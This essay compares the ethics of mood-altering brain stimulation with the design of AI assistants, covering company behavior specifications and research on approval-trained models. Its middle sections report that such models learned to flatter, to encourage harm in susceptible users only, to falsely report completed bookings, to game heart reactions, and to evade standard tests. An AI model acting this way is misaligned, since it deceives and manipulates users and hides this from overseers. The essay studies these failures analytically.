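She finds better reasons for restraint outside the definition of health. Surgical skill is scarce, and doctors should not use it for minor goals. Patients may lose trust in doctors who stray far from their usual work, especially with an experimental treatment. Doctors also have no training in how people should live, and people don't ask them for advice on choices such as which house to buy. Finally, even where doctors may provide an enhancement, they don't have to, since refusing to reshape a nose is very different from refusing to remove an appendix.

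Scarcity matters little in these two cases, since both patients had already had the operation. The argument from expertise is stronger, but it also counts against Denys. If a psychiatrist has no special knowledge of what makes a life go well, he is in a poor position to tell a patient that her happiness isn't worth keeping.

### Feeling happy and living well

The woman may have felt happy without being better off. Philosophers use "well-being" for how well a life is going for the person living it, and Schermer distinguishes three kinds of theory about it. Mental state theories hold that only experience counts, which would mean the woman's life improved when she began to feel happy. Preference theories hold that a life goes well when the person's desires are fulfilled, usually on the condition that those desires are well informed. Objective theories hold that some things, such as friendship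 or knowledge, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them.

The best-known argument against mental state theories is Robert Nozick's experience machine. Nozick asks readers to imagine a machine that attaches to the brain and provides any experience they like. He thinks people would refuse to spend their lives connected to it, because they care about what they actually do and who they become, and want to live in the real world. Schermer thinks the argument applies to the OCD patient, perhaps with more force. The electrode gave her only a mood, without even the illusion of a success or a friendship to be happy about. If her compulsions still kept her from working or having relationships, her life may not have improved at all.

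The comparison is limited because Nozick's readers would have to give up an ordinary life to enter the machine, whereas this patient would have gone on living her own life in a better mood. The demand that feelings have reasons is also too strong. Severe depression may have no reason in a patient's circumstances either, and few people object when a drug or an electrical current relieves it. Synofzik's lecture to his patient suggests that a more useful test is whether the person's mood still responds to events. Someone who can still enjoy good news and be troubled by bad news remains in contact with the world, whatever raised their average mood.

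Schermer prefers a theory by the philosopher L. W. Sumner, who identifies well-being with *authentic happiness*. Sumner defines happiness as satisfaction with one's life as a whole, which includes both judging that life is going well and experiencing it as fulfilling. This satisfaction is authentic only if the person is informed about the circumstances of their life and judges it by their own values.

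On this account, Schermer thinks the stimulation probably did not make the woman better off. Once she understood that the current produced her mood and that her compulsions were as disabling as before, she would probably conclude that she was living an illusion. But Schermer allows that the woman might decide otherwise, since without the happiness she would be anxious and depressed as well as disabled, and "artificial" happiness may be preferable to realistic misery. If she was well informed and still thought her life went better with the device on, then the stimulation did make her better off.

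The answer therefore depends on a conversation with the patient. In the account Denys gave the newspaper, he seems to have answered her at once.

### The charge of paternalism

Paternalism means overriding a person's wishes for their own good. Schermer takes the charge seriously but thinks that respect for autonomy mainly protects patients from treatment they do not want. It doesn't entitle them to whatever they request, because that would turn the doctor into a tool for satisfying the patient's desires. On this view, Denys was not obliged to grant the woman's wish even if it was autonomous. Schermer thinks it could have been, despite the current's influence on it. Schermer concludes that switching the device off was probably justified, although a final judgment would require more detail about the case.

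Her reasoning supports Synofzik better than it supports Denys. Synofzik declined to add something and left his patient with a normal mood and milder symptoms. Denys ended a state that his patient already had and valued, so she was partly asking to be left alone. Denys's best defense is that the team had not yet found a setting that relieved her compulsions and needed to keep looking. That would justify switching off the happy setting for the time being, but not refusing to return to it if the search failed.

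### Removing a burden or restoring pleasure

The two refusals leave open what the right target for mood would be, and researchers who treat depression with DBS disagree about it. Helen Mayberg, who led the trial that Susan took part in, told Frank that making people happy is not her job. She says she brings patients "from minus 10 to 0," and that what they do from there is their own responsibility. She sees depression as an active process that causes psychological pain. To quiet that process, she stimulates area 25, a small region that brain scans had shown to be overactive in depressed patients. She compares the result to taking one's foot off the brake.

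One of Mayberg's patients, who had once had an alcohol problem, went home after the operation and waited for the electrodes to make her feel intoxicated. Mayberg had to explain that this would not happen. The treatment had reduced the woman's symptoms, and she would have to put something in their place herself.

Schlaepfer, at the University of Bonn, considers loss of pleasure the central symptom of depression and everything else secondary. Desire and enjoyment drive people to pursue goals, so he and the surgeon Volker Coenen stimulate the reward system directly. Mayberg calls this "injecting positive" and predicts that it will produce patients "who demand more and more current." Schlaepfer replies that his group has never seen hypomania in patients stimulated in the medial forebrain bundle, a tract of fibers in the reward system, and that at worst, too much current makes them feel as if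 they have drunk too much coffee.

His reply covers one brain target and one group's patients. The man in Tübingen had electrodes in another part of the reward system, and he did become euphoric and ask for more, though only a little more. As a coauthor of the paper about this patient, Schlaepfer also accepted that pleasure needs an upper limit.

A clinician who removes a burden can stop when it is gone, but one who adds pleasure has to choose a level, and some patients will want a higher one. The difference is less clear in practice because relief can feel like a gain. When Mayberg's team first stimulated area 25 in a patient in 2003, the patient reported a sudden great calm and compared it to seeing the first shoots of spring after a long winter. The feeling disappeared when the team turned the current off. Mayberg says that the lasting benefit came gradually and had nothing to do with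 euphoria. Still, nobody can directly measure when a patient's burden is gone.

### What an assistant may aim at

Developers of AI assistants face the same choice with less guidance, because most users have no illness whose relief would show that the work is done. Suppose a woman has just quarreled with her manager and asks an assistant for help with an angry email. The best reply depends on what the assistant is supposed to achieve.

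| Aim | A reply that serves it | When the job is finished |
|---|---|---|
| Momentary mood | Tell her that her anger is justified | At no fixed point, since she could always feel better |
| Satisfaction | Write a draft that she will rate highly | When she approves |
| Retention | Keep her talking about the manager and give her a reason to come back | Never |
| Her stated goal | Write the angry email | When the email is written |
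| Long-term well-being | Write it, and ask whether she wants to wait until morning to send it | When someone judges that she is better off |

Improving mood or increasing retention has no natural stopping point, so both aims raise Mayberg's worry about patients who keep asking for more current. Serving the user's stated goal resembles her approach, in that the assistant removes a problem and leaves the rest to the user. But a stated goal can be a mistake, and sometimes the goal is simply to feel better. An assistant that aims at long-term well-being can catch such mistakes, but then someone has to decide what is good for the user, which again raises the charge of paternalism. A developer therefore has to combine several of these aims and decide which takes priority when they conflict.

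### What OpenAI and Anthropic have written

OpenAI and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, both publish documents describing how their models should behave, and they use these documents in training.

OpenAI revised its document, the Model Spec, on October 29, 2026, explaining in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. The new version has five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes two that bear on users' well-being. *Human agency* means leaving people better able to understand their situation and to make and carry out their own choices. *Care* means considering the situation of anyone the model's actions affect, observing the norms of the setting, and being dependable.

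*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the passage closest to the dispute between Denys and his patient. In the passage, OpenAI describes two ways a model can go wrong. A model that "optimizes for immediate approval" is least useful in situations people did not foresee, where they most need good judgment. A model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" substitutes its own judgment for the person's and risks paternalism.

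OpenAI proposes that the model consider how the user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences, or a chance to think more deliberately. The model may then raise these points. OpenAI gives the example of a user who might later regret sending an angry email. But the model should not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has already made.

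This caution fits OpenAI's broader position. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the company says it does not want models to pursue the benefit of humanity on their own initiative. It says that if it trained them to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level." Schermer similarly argues that doctors have no special competence to judge how people should live.

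Anthropic gives its models more responsibility for the user's welfare. *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) asks Claude to consider a user's "long-term flourishing" as well as what the user wants at the moment, without being paternalistic or dishonest. Claude should also respect the user's right to make decisions about their own life. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude may object but should still try to fix it that way.

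Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should not flatter users or encourage excessive engagement or dependence that isn't in their genuine interest. Acceptable reliance is the kind "a person would endorse on reflection." Relying on Claude for code is fine if the person doesn't want to learn how to write it, but the case is different if they have said they want to improve their skills. When a person relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support. Anthropic wants Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, because it adds value to people's lives and not because they feel compelled to return.

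Endorsement on reflection is close to Sumner's account of well-being, in which an informed person judges their life by their own values. Both are hard to apply in practice because the reflection usually hasn't happened, so the model has to guess its outcome. OpenAI tells the model to raise the question and let the user decide. Anthropic also warns against assuming too much about what a user "really" wants, but it allows Claude to act on a reasonable inference that a person's dependence is bad for them. That could help someone who is sliding into isolation and would never ask for help, but it also means a wrong inference does more damage.

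In the constitution's weakest sentence, Anthropic writes that it wants people to leave their interactions with Claude "feeling better off." Denys's patient felt better off too. The surrounding text makes clear that Anthropic also wants the improvement to be real, but the feeling is much easier to measure.

Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's guidance clearly settles what an assistant should do if a lonely user asks it to reassure him every evening and never to suggest that he call a friend. Suppose he understands the request and has thought about it. Under OpenAI's guidance, the assistant would probably mention its concern and then do as he asks. Anthropic's guidance gives reasons for and against complying, since he has endorsed the reliance but it may still harm him. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in OpenAI's document have answers that are obvious for several reasons, so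 they teach little about hard cases like this one.

### Who can see and change the aim

A patient can ask the clinician what a stimulator is set to achieve, whereas the two companies' documents tell users only part of what steers their assistant. The October 2025 Model Spec ranks instructions by authority (OpenAI, 2025), and Mowshowitz reports that the 2026 revision left the order fundamentally unchanged. OpenAI's fixed rules come first, followed by the instructions it adds for particular products, those of any outside developer who builds an app on the model, those of the user, and finally weak defaults. OpenAI noted that users may not know that the instructions from OpenAI and the developer exist. A company running a companion app could tell the model to be affectionate and keep conversations going without the user seeing those instructions.

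Such instructions have limits. OpenAI has pledged not to allow its models to be used for manipulation at scale or for undermining human autonomy, and Mowshowitz reports that this commitment is still in place. Anthropic trusts the companies that build on Claude more than it trusts users, but it gives users some protections that those companies cannot remove.

Within those limits, OpenAI gives developers broad latitude, reasoning that those who impose overly restrictive rules on users will be less competitive. Competition may well hurt a developer whose assistant refuses too much, but it doesn't protect users from an assistant that pleases them too much. Users can leave an assistant that refuses them for one that doesn't, just as the man from Tübingen could have looked for another doctor.

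*OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of OpenAI's rules are defaults that users and developers can change. For example, a user can ask the model to argue for one side, but the model should not take that side merely because it thinks the user would like to hear it. Users cannot change how the model is trained, including how much their approval counts in training.

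The models' behavior may also differ from the published aims. OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec, and Anthropic warns on the web page for *Claude's Constitution* that Claude's behavior may not always match the document's ideals.

Independent testing suggests that supporting people's agency is one of the harder aims to achieve. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues ran 48,540 simulated conversations with ten models and had another AI model score the replies. The tested models showed the desirable behaviors in 68.7% of evaluations but avoided the undesirable ones in 53.1%. Emotional support was a common strength. The weakest area was helping users learn and develop skills, where the models showed the desirable behaviors in 45.9% of evaluations and avoided the undesirable ones in 16.3%.

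The researchers simulated the users in these conversations and chose which behaviors counted as good, so the percentages do not measure harm to real people. Human experts agreed with the automated scores in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed. The differences between models may be more informative than the averages. The ten models spanned 38.6 percentage points in how often they avoided undesirable behavior, but only 15.9 points in how often they showed desirable behavior. A person choosing an assistant therefore has more to gain from comparing how well models avoid undesirable behavior.

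## What happens when a system learns from the user's approval

Even if a company says its assistant should serve users' long-term well-being, it has to train the model on something it can measure. Users' approval is easy to collect, and people usually approve of what helps them. But a reply can also gain a user's approval by changing the user's mental state.

### How training on approval can produce manipulation

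Reinforcement learning becomes a cycle when the ratings come from users. The model chooses its words partly at random, so similar messages get different replies. Some users rate the replies they get as good or bad, training makes the kinds of reply they approved of more likely, and the updated model then talks to users again.

Suppose a man tells a model that he plans to quit his job and open a bar. He may give a thumbs-up to a reply that points out a cost he had overlooked, because it helped him. He may also give one to a reply that praises the plan, because it made him more excited. Training treats the two ratings alike, so it reinforces whatever produced them, including raising his excitement. If praise wins approval more often than warnings do, the model will come to praise more plans, even though nobody at the company wanted it to persuade users to carry them out.

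Shapira and colleagues found that training increases agreement where agreeing replies have a higher average score than corrections. They also showed mathematically that comparing averages reliably predicts the effect of training only when the training is light. Under heavy training, a few agreeing replies with extremely high scores can outweigh a better average for the corrections, so a trait that shrinks in a short training run can grow in a long one.

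Training amplifies behavior the model already shows, even if that behavior is very rare. Suppose one reply in a hundred encourages a bad plan, and each round of training triples the odds of such a reply. The share rises to about 3% after one round, 21% after three and 71% after five. Someone who tested the original model with 20 questions would probably not have seen any such replies.

### An experiment with simulated users

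In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a language model on simulated user feedback, with language models playing the users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all of their test conversations. Another model judged how the user in each conversation would rate the replies. The researchers trained on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings, and repeated this until the ratings stopped rising. Their training method needs only single replies marked good or bad, which is the kind of data a thumbs-up button provides.

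They built four settings in which a bad reply could earn a better rating than an honest one.

| Setting | What earned a better rating | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-like talk | Support for a user's wish to take drugs, steal or be violent | Encourage the behavior and leave out its consequences |
| Booking a trip | Not mentioning that the booking tool had failed | Report a successful booking, or steer the user away from booking |
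| Advice on trying something harmful, such as smoking | A good experience after the user went ahead | Omit the drawbacks, so that more users went ahead |
| Political questions | Agreement with the user's opinion | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

The harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued.

The advice setting shows most clearly how training can reward a model for changing the user. The users there had not decided whether to act, and those who did had a good experience and tended to rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The model therefore earned better ratings by getting more of them to act. In the therapy setting, the users already wanted to do something harmful, and the model only had to encourage them.

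At first, every simulated user rewarded bad replies. Williams and colleagues thought this was unrealistic for the therapy setting, since many real people would value a hard truth. So they divided the users into a susceptible group, who rated harmful encouragement highly, and a group who did not. Each conversation began with background on the user, which suggested that the person either was gullible and dependent on the chatbot or made their own decisions.

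Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful behavior in them and gave the others appropriate advice. This also happened when their background descriptions did not call the susceptible users gullible. This strategy earns the most approval because each group gets the replies it rewards. Personalization, which companies advertise as a benefit, also fits replies to what each user rewards.

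Targeting also makes the problem harder to detect. The researchers ran standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language on the model trained with 2% susceptible users, and its scores matched those of the original model. Nothing in the test questions marked the person asking as susceptible, so they did not trigger the targeted behavior.

### Why the remedies partly failed

Williams and colleagues mixed conventional safety examples into the training data. Harmful behavior in the therapy setting hardly decreased, even when these examples made up as much as 75% of the data. But the model's scores on the standard tests improved, so a company relying on those tests would have thought the remedy had worked.

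They also had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, filter out harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, but no version of the filter they tried was clearly the best. In the booking setting, the model stopped inventing successful bookings and instead learned to discourage users from booking at all, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter was worse at recognizing this behavior as harmful. In the therapy and political settings, it removed most of the openly harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behavior from the borderline ones that remained.

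Shapira and colleagues propose a more targeted remedy, a penalty on agreement just large enough to stop training from increasing it. This would deal with agreement, but someone has to identify an unwanted trait before they can penalize it. The penalty would not have applied to the booking model's questions about the weather, because they were not agreement.

When the researchers had a model reason in writing before it replied, it nearly always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. They warn that written reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its reply, so it is weak evidence about intent. The finding still suggests that a developer cannot rely on the model's own explanation to reveal the problem.

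### How far the simulation can be trusted

The original model was small, but Williams and colleagues found the same pattern in the Gemma-2 family, including a version with 27 billion parameters. The simulated ratings are a more serious limitation. The researchers wrote the instructions that determined what the users rewarded, and they concede that the advice setting was unrealistic. The experiment shows what approval training can do if some people reward harmful replies, but not how many people do. It also provides little evidence about slow influence, because the conversations had only one or two exchanges. Extending them to as many as ten made the training unstable and produced no more harm.

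The researchers did not try the experiment on real people, which would have been expensive and ethically doubtful. They point instead to a study by Wen and colleagues from the same year, in which training on human ratings led models to mislead the raters about factual and coding questions. Those raters were outsiders judging the model's work, and a model normally has no information about them. It can therefore learn tricks that work on raters in general, but it cannot tailor them to one rater's weaknesses as it can with a user who has just described their life.

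### Training on real users' hearts

The closest published test with real users is Meta's *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained a model on "Love" reactions, the heart emojis that users can attach to the Meta AI chatbot's replies. Only about one reply in a thousand receives a heart, and many of the hearts come at the end of a conversation or when people are bonding with the chatbot.

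The researchers trained a reward model to predict which replies would get a heart, then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They rewarded all three for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and safety (0.3), and gave hearts a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, a weight of 0.1 increased hearts by 9.7% and a weight of 0.3 increased them by 28%.

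The most visible change was a more cheerful tone. When hearts were weighted too heavily, the model also learned to end its replies with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!", which attracted hearts without helping anyone. Helpfulness scores fell further as the weight on hearts rose, and safety scores fell in both heart-trained versions. The researchers also found that the reward model sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, because people rarely give a heart to a chatbot that refuses their request. Removing such examples from the training data made little difference, so they relied on the separate safety reward to counteract the bias.

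Hearts had some value as a signal, since they mostly went together with helpfulness, and the researchers thought the version with the smaller weight struck a healthy balance. Their main evidence that hearts indicate lasting satisfaction is that users who gave more of them were more likely to be active the following week. But that shows retention, which a company can increase without making anyone better off.

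This experiment removes two of the doubts about the simulation, since the model was large and the reactions came from real people. However, the model gamed the signal with overly sweet goodbyes, which is much milder than encouraging someone to take drugs.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's April 2025 update combined the thumbs-up signal with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it separately. OpenAI says users' ratings can favor agreeable replies and probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy. In some cases, the model's memory of earlier conversations made the sycophancy worse, but the company had no evidence that memory does so in general.

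The day before it began the rollback, OpenAI reduced much of the harm with a quicker fix, a change to the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation).

The episode fits the theory, but it does not prove that the thumbs signal was the cause. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and blamed a combination of changes. Its account does not compare versions of the model trained with and without the new signal, which would be needed to isolate the signal's effect.

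The failure was also the easiest kind to notice, because the model became more flattering with users in general. If it had changed only with a small group of susceptible users, average ratings might have stayed high and testers would probably have seen nothing odd. OpenAI has since promised to treat behavior problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when user tests look good.

In its first statement about the update, the company blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help when people come to regret advice they liked at first, but less so if months of flattery have changed what they consider good advice.

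### What agreeable advice does to people

None of this establishes that agreeable replies change the people who read them. Several recent experiments tested this by randomly assigning people to chatbots that differed in how readily they agreed with users.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic, 800 participants each discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The chatbot either endorsed their actions or disapproved of them. On a seven-point scale, participants whose chatbot endorsed their actions rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right and 0.49 points less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, in which people imagined themselves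 in a dilemma and read a single reply.

These effects are hard to interpret because one group heard that they had been right and the other that they had been wrong. The difference between the groups therefore combines the effect of flattery with the effect of criticism. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral group, and explain that people often took "neutral" replies as approval.

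Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, did include a neutral chatbot, using a second program to remove validating language from its replies. In one of their experiments, 1,099 people discussed a conflict. Those who talked to the sycophantic version were no more likely to blame the other person, and no worse at taking that person's perspective, than those who talked to the neutral one. Cheng and colleagues measured slightly different outcomes, but the result suggests that part of the earlier effect came from the criticism.

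The same team also ran a three-week trial with 1,364 people. Each person either had 12 conversations with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or had none. The team chose topics where uncritical support could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. People who used the sycophantic chatbot ended up less satisfied with their social lives than those who used the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). Their preference for advice from friends and family over the chatbot's was also weaker, by 0.37 points. Both effects are small, at about a fifth of a standard deviation.

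Participants in the sycophantic group spent as much time with other people, felt about as well understood by them, and were no less humble about their own opinions. Their emotional well-being was also no different. The drop in social satisfaction was an exploratory result, so it needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

### When sycophantic advice still helps

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, the economists Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,510 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how much money to share with a stranger or how to invest. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then decided either without help, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning.

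The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. Of the considerations it raised, 62% supported the user's leaning, and it tended to flatter users in all 30 tasks. Even so, it drew people away from their initial leanings. Without a chatbot, people leaning in opposite directions made choices about 1.03 standard deviations apart. After a chat, the gap was 0.22 standard deviations smaller. In tasks with a correct answer, people's errors were also 0.12 standard deviations smaller. Of 249 researchers the economists surveyed, 82.3% had predicted that the chatbot would push people further apart.

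Conlon and Schwardmann think the chatbot helped because it also mentioned things people had overlooked. More than a third of its considerations went against the user's leaning, and those were probably the ones the user was least likely to have thought of. In the experiment's more sycophantic version, 77% of the considerations supported the user's leaning, and the benefit disappeared. But the extra sycophancy did not make people's choices more extreme than having no chatbot, since they were about as far apart in both cases.

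This is good evidence that sycophantic advice is not always worse than none, but it is weaker evidence about the conversations that cause the most concern. Deciding how to divide three dollars does not threaten anyone's self-image, and the economists expect that sycophancy may do more harm where people's identity or ego is involved.

### One-sided evidence matters more than praise

A chatbot can mislead people without flattering them, by choosing examples that fit what they already believe. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows mathematically that this would mislead even a perfectly rational person who assumed the examples were a fair sample. The person would become more confident with each example, not knowing that the chatbot chose it because it fit their belief.

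They tested the idea on 557 people with a classic puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4 and 6 and had to guess the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers are even. Many people guess something narrower, such as "increases by two". A chatbot then gave them further examples. The rule was found by 29.5% of participants when the examples were random sets of even numbers, compared with 5.9% when GPT-5.1 chose the examples without special instructions.

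In one planned comparison, people who received examples chosen to confirm their guess found the rule less often than people who received examples chosen to contradict it (8.4% against 14.1%), but the difference was not statistically significant. Of the people whose chatbot was told to praise their thinking, 11.8% found the rule, so enthusiastic praise was at least no worse than the model's ordinary behavior.

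Other experiments also suggest that content matters more than tone. Rathje and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, had 3,285 people discuss political topics with chatbots. Brief conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's views more extreme and more certain. This effect came from a one-sided choice of facts, while validation made the conversation more enjoyable. Conlon and Schwardmann note that standard models had no such effect in that study. In their own study, the share of supporting arguments predicted people's choices better than flattery did. Cheng and colleagues found that making replies warm or machine-like did not significantly change how right people felt.

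Removing compliments from a model's responses would make them less pleasant but perhaps not much less misleading. A model can also distort someone's view using only true statements, so checking each statement for accuracy would not reveal the distortion.

### Do people approve of sycophancy?

Approval training makes a model more sycophantic only if people reward sycophancy, and the evidence that they do is mixed. Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues rated sycophantic replies 9 to 15% higher in quality, and in the live conversations they were 13% more inclined to use the sycophantic model again. Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three unlabeled chatbots, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it often said it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it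 gave the most useful advice.

In the economists' experiment, people slightly preferred *less* sycophancy. They rated the more sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points less useful on a five-point scale and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again. This is probably because they were comparing it with a chatbot that was already fairly sycophantic, while the other two teams used neutral or critical alternatives, and people may enjoy some agreement but get tired of it when there is more.

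If so, approval training has a natural limit for the average user. The limit does little to protect people who want much more agreement than most, because a model that can recognize them can give it to them.

### A brain rhythm and a thumbs-up

The rhythm that an adaptive brain stimulator follows can also mislead, since a patient may become elated while the rhythm stays within its thresholds.

A thumbs-up is still much easier to game than the stimulator's reading. The stimulator follows a fixed rule within the clinician's limits and does not try out new patterns of stimulation to keep those that improve its reading. An assistant can produce almost any sentence, and training searches for whatever earns approval. The stimulator also does not use the patient's opinion, so changing that opinion would not improve its reading.

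The advantage comes from the signal and the fixed rule, and an implant could lose both. A device that adjusted itself to maximize the happiness ratings of the man in Tübingen would have settled at 4 volts. He might not have objected, since he later asked for more happiness. Designers of closed-loop treatment for depression will face this problem if they let patients' own mood ratings control the current.

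A reply that sways the user who rates it gets a higher rating than it deserves. Careless mistakes go in both directions and largely cancel out over many ratings, but these errors all favor the reply, so collecting more ratings does not correct them. Training on the inflated ratings makes replies that sway users more common.

People are also poor at noticing when this happens to them. Rathje and colleagues found that participants saw sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased. In one experiment by Cheng and colleagues, participants who believed a reply came from an AI trusted it less and rated it lower than those who believed it came from a person, but it influenced them just as much. A low rating therefore does not show that a reply did not influence the user's judgment.

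Ratings are more trustworthy when users can find out that the assistant served them badly. Someone whose assistant invented a flight booking will find out by the time they reach the airport, and would give a low rating if asked after the trip. But someone whose assistant helped talk them out of apologizing to a friend may never find out what an apology would have achieved, and may still rate the conversation highly years later.

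## Who is in control when the system adjusts itself

A closed-loop implant does not depend on patients' ratings, so patients no longer take part in each decision. This matters more when the device adjusts mood than when it adjusts wrist stiffness.

### A closed-loop implant for depression

Scangos, Khambhati and colleagues (2021), in *Closed-loop neuromodulation in an individual with treatment-resistant depression*, treated a 36-year-old woman whose severe depression had begun in childhood. Antidepressants and electroconvulsive therapy had not helped her. She had one operation to find out what a brain-stimulation device should measure and where it should stimulate, and a second to implant the device.

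In the first operation, surgeons placed ten temporary electrodes in brain regions involved in emotion. Over the next ten days, the researchers recorded her brain activity while she completed 335 symptom ratings. They sorted the ratings into high and low severity, then used machine learning to look for brain activity that distinguished the two. The strength of a fast rhythm called gamma in one of these regions, the amygdala, alone identified the high-severity periods with 77% accuracy. Researchers call such a measurable sign a biomarker.

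They also stimulated the different regions. Stimulating the right ventral capsule and ventral striatum, an area linked to the brain's reward system, relieved her symptoms in 11 of 13 trials. In the few trials where they could also check the biomarker, it fell when she improved and not otherwise.

Surgeons then implanted a NeuroPace stimulator, a device that doctors already used for epilepsy, with one electrode in the amygdala and another in the area that had responded best. The treatment followed a simple rule:

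1. The device measures gamma activity in the amygdala.
2. When the activity crosses a threshold that the researchers chose, the device delivers six seconds of stimulation at 1 milliamp.
3. It then goes back to measuring, and stops for the day after 300 bursts, or 30 minutes of stimulation in total.

The researchers set the daily limit so that evening stimulation would not disturb the woman's sleep. The device detected the pattern 468 times on an average day, so it must often have reached the limit. She could not feel the bursts at the usual setting, but she could at 2 milliamps, and on some trials the stimulation worked less well at that level.

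The morning after treatment began, the patient's rating of her own depression had fallen from 77 to 23. Her score on a standard depression scale fell from 33 to 14 in 12 days, and several months later it dropped below 10, which counts as remission. Only about 3.5% of such patients recover within a year with ordinary treatment. But the study had only one patient, and the clinicians who assessed her sometimes knew what stimulation she was getting. The study also did not show that the timing of the bursts mattered. The number of detections rose and fell with her symptoms, so the device was tracking something related to her depression, but 300 bursts at random times might have helped her as much.

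The woman's ratings determined which periods counted as good, and so defined the target state. The researchers turned that target into a threshold, which the device applied without further input from her. She kept rating her mood at home two or three times a day, but those ratings were used to evaluate the treatment, not to adjust it. OpenAI's user trial of the GPT-4o update did not separate evaluation from adjustment in this way.

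### How far closed-loop treatment has come

The most advanced closed-loop devices target seizures, pain or movement. The results in this table come from Lu and Miao's September 2026 review.

| Condition | What the device follows | Stage | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epilepsy | Signs of a seizure in brain activity | Approved in the US | Median fall of 82% in seizures after three years, in 324 patients |
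| Chronic pain | The spinal cord's response to stimulation | Approved in the US | 79% of patients had at least half their pain relieved at 12 months |
| Parkinson's disease | The rhythm near the electrode | Approved in the US since February 2025 | Similar movement to constant stimulation, with fewer side effects, in 62 patients |
| Depression | Amygdala gamma activity | Single patient or early pilot | Remission in the patient described above |

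In newer Parkinson's disease trials, devices adjust the current to what the patient is doing. Fleeting, Moraud and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank*, describe a device that changes the current each time the patient swings a leg forward. Five patients tried it, and in a blinded comparison with constant stimulation it reduced falls without making their other movements worse. Another team tested a device that detects from brain activity whether the patient is sitting, standing or walking, and changes its settings to match. That test involved three people. Both studies are very small, but patients clearly want to fall less often.

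Psychiatric studies are rarer. The review *Intracranial closed-loop neuromodulation as an intervention for neuropsychiatric disorders* found only five from 2021 to 2024, with one to five patients each. Two were on OCD, and the other three were on depression, post-traumatic stress disorder and binge eating.

Researchers have good reason to keep trying. *Emerging Neural Recording and Neurostimulation Technologies Based on Brain–Computer Interface* reports that two large depression trials ended early because interim results showed no significant difference between active stimulation and the control condition. One possible explanation is that patients need stimulation in different places and at different times. The right biomarker may also vary between patients. In three depressed patients described in *Proceedings of the 11th Annual Deep Brain Stimulation Think Tank*, more high-frequency activity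 in prefrontal regions went with milder depression, whereas in Scangos's patient, more gamma activity in the amygdala went with worse depression. These findings do not conflict, because the recordings came from different regions, but doctors probably cannot copy one patient's settings to another. A larger trial would therefore have to test the procedure for finding each patient's biomarker and target.

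### Adjusting a tremor and adjusting a mood

*Researcher Perspectives on Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Trials* (Muñoz, Kostick and colleagues, 2020) reports interviews with 23 researchers, nearly all of whom worked on adaptive stimulation. Patients' autonomy and control over stimulation came up in 57% of the interviews, less often than data privacy (91%) or safety (83%). These figures don't measure how serious the researchers thought each issue was.

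One researcher imagined a patient saying, "A tremor doesn't represent me. It's a dysfunction." By contrast, the researcher thought mood, anxiety and energy were "much more your core sense of being." The researcher was guessing how patients feel. Another researcher said the patients in their trial trusted the people controlling the device and did not seem to worry about their agency.

Another, more practical difference, as one interviewee pointed out, is that the normal amount of tremor is none, but it is hard to say how much worrying about dirt or order is normal for someone with OCD. A second interviewee described a patient having a wonderful weekend at a family wedding. If the device misclassifies this joy as hypomania and reduces the stimulation, the patient's depression or compulsions may return during the wedding.

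The device that Scangos and colleagues used would not have that problem, because it responds only to signs of depression. But its rule does not distinguish depression from grief, so if mourning raised the same rhythm, the device would stimulate after a funeral. Synofzik wanted his patient's mood to remain free to respond to events, and a closed-loop device could gradually undermine that freedom without anyone noticing.

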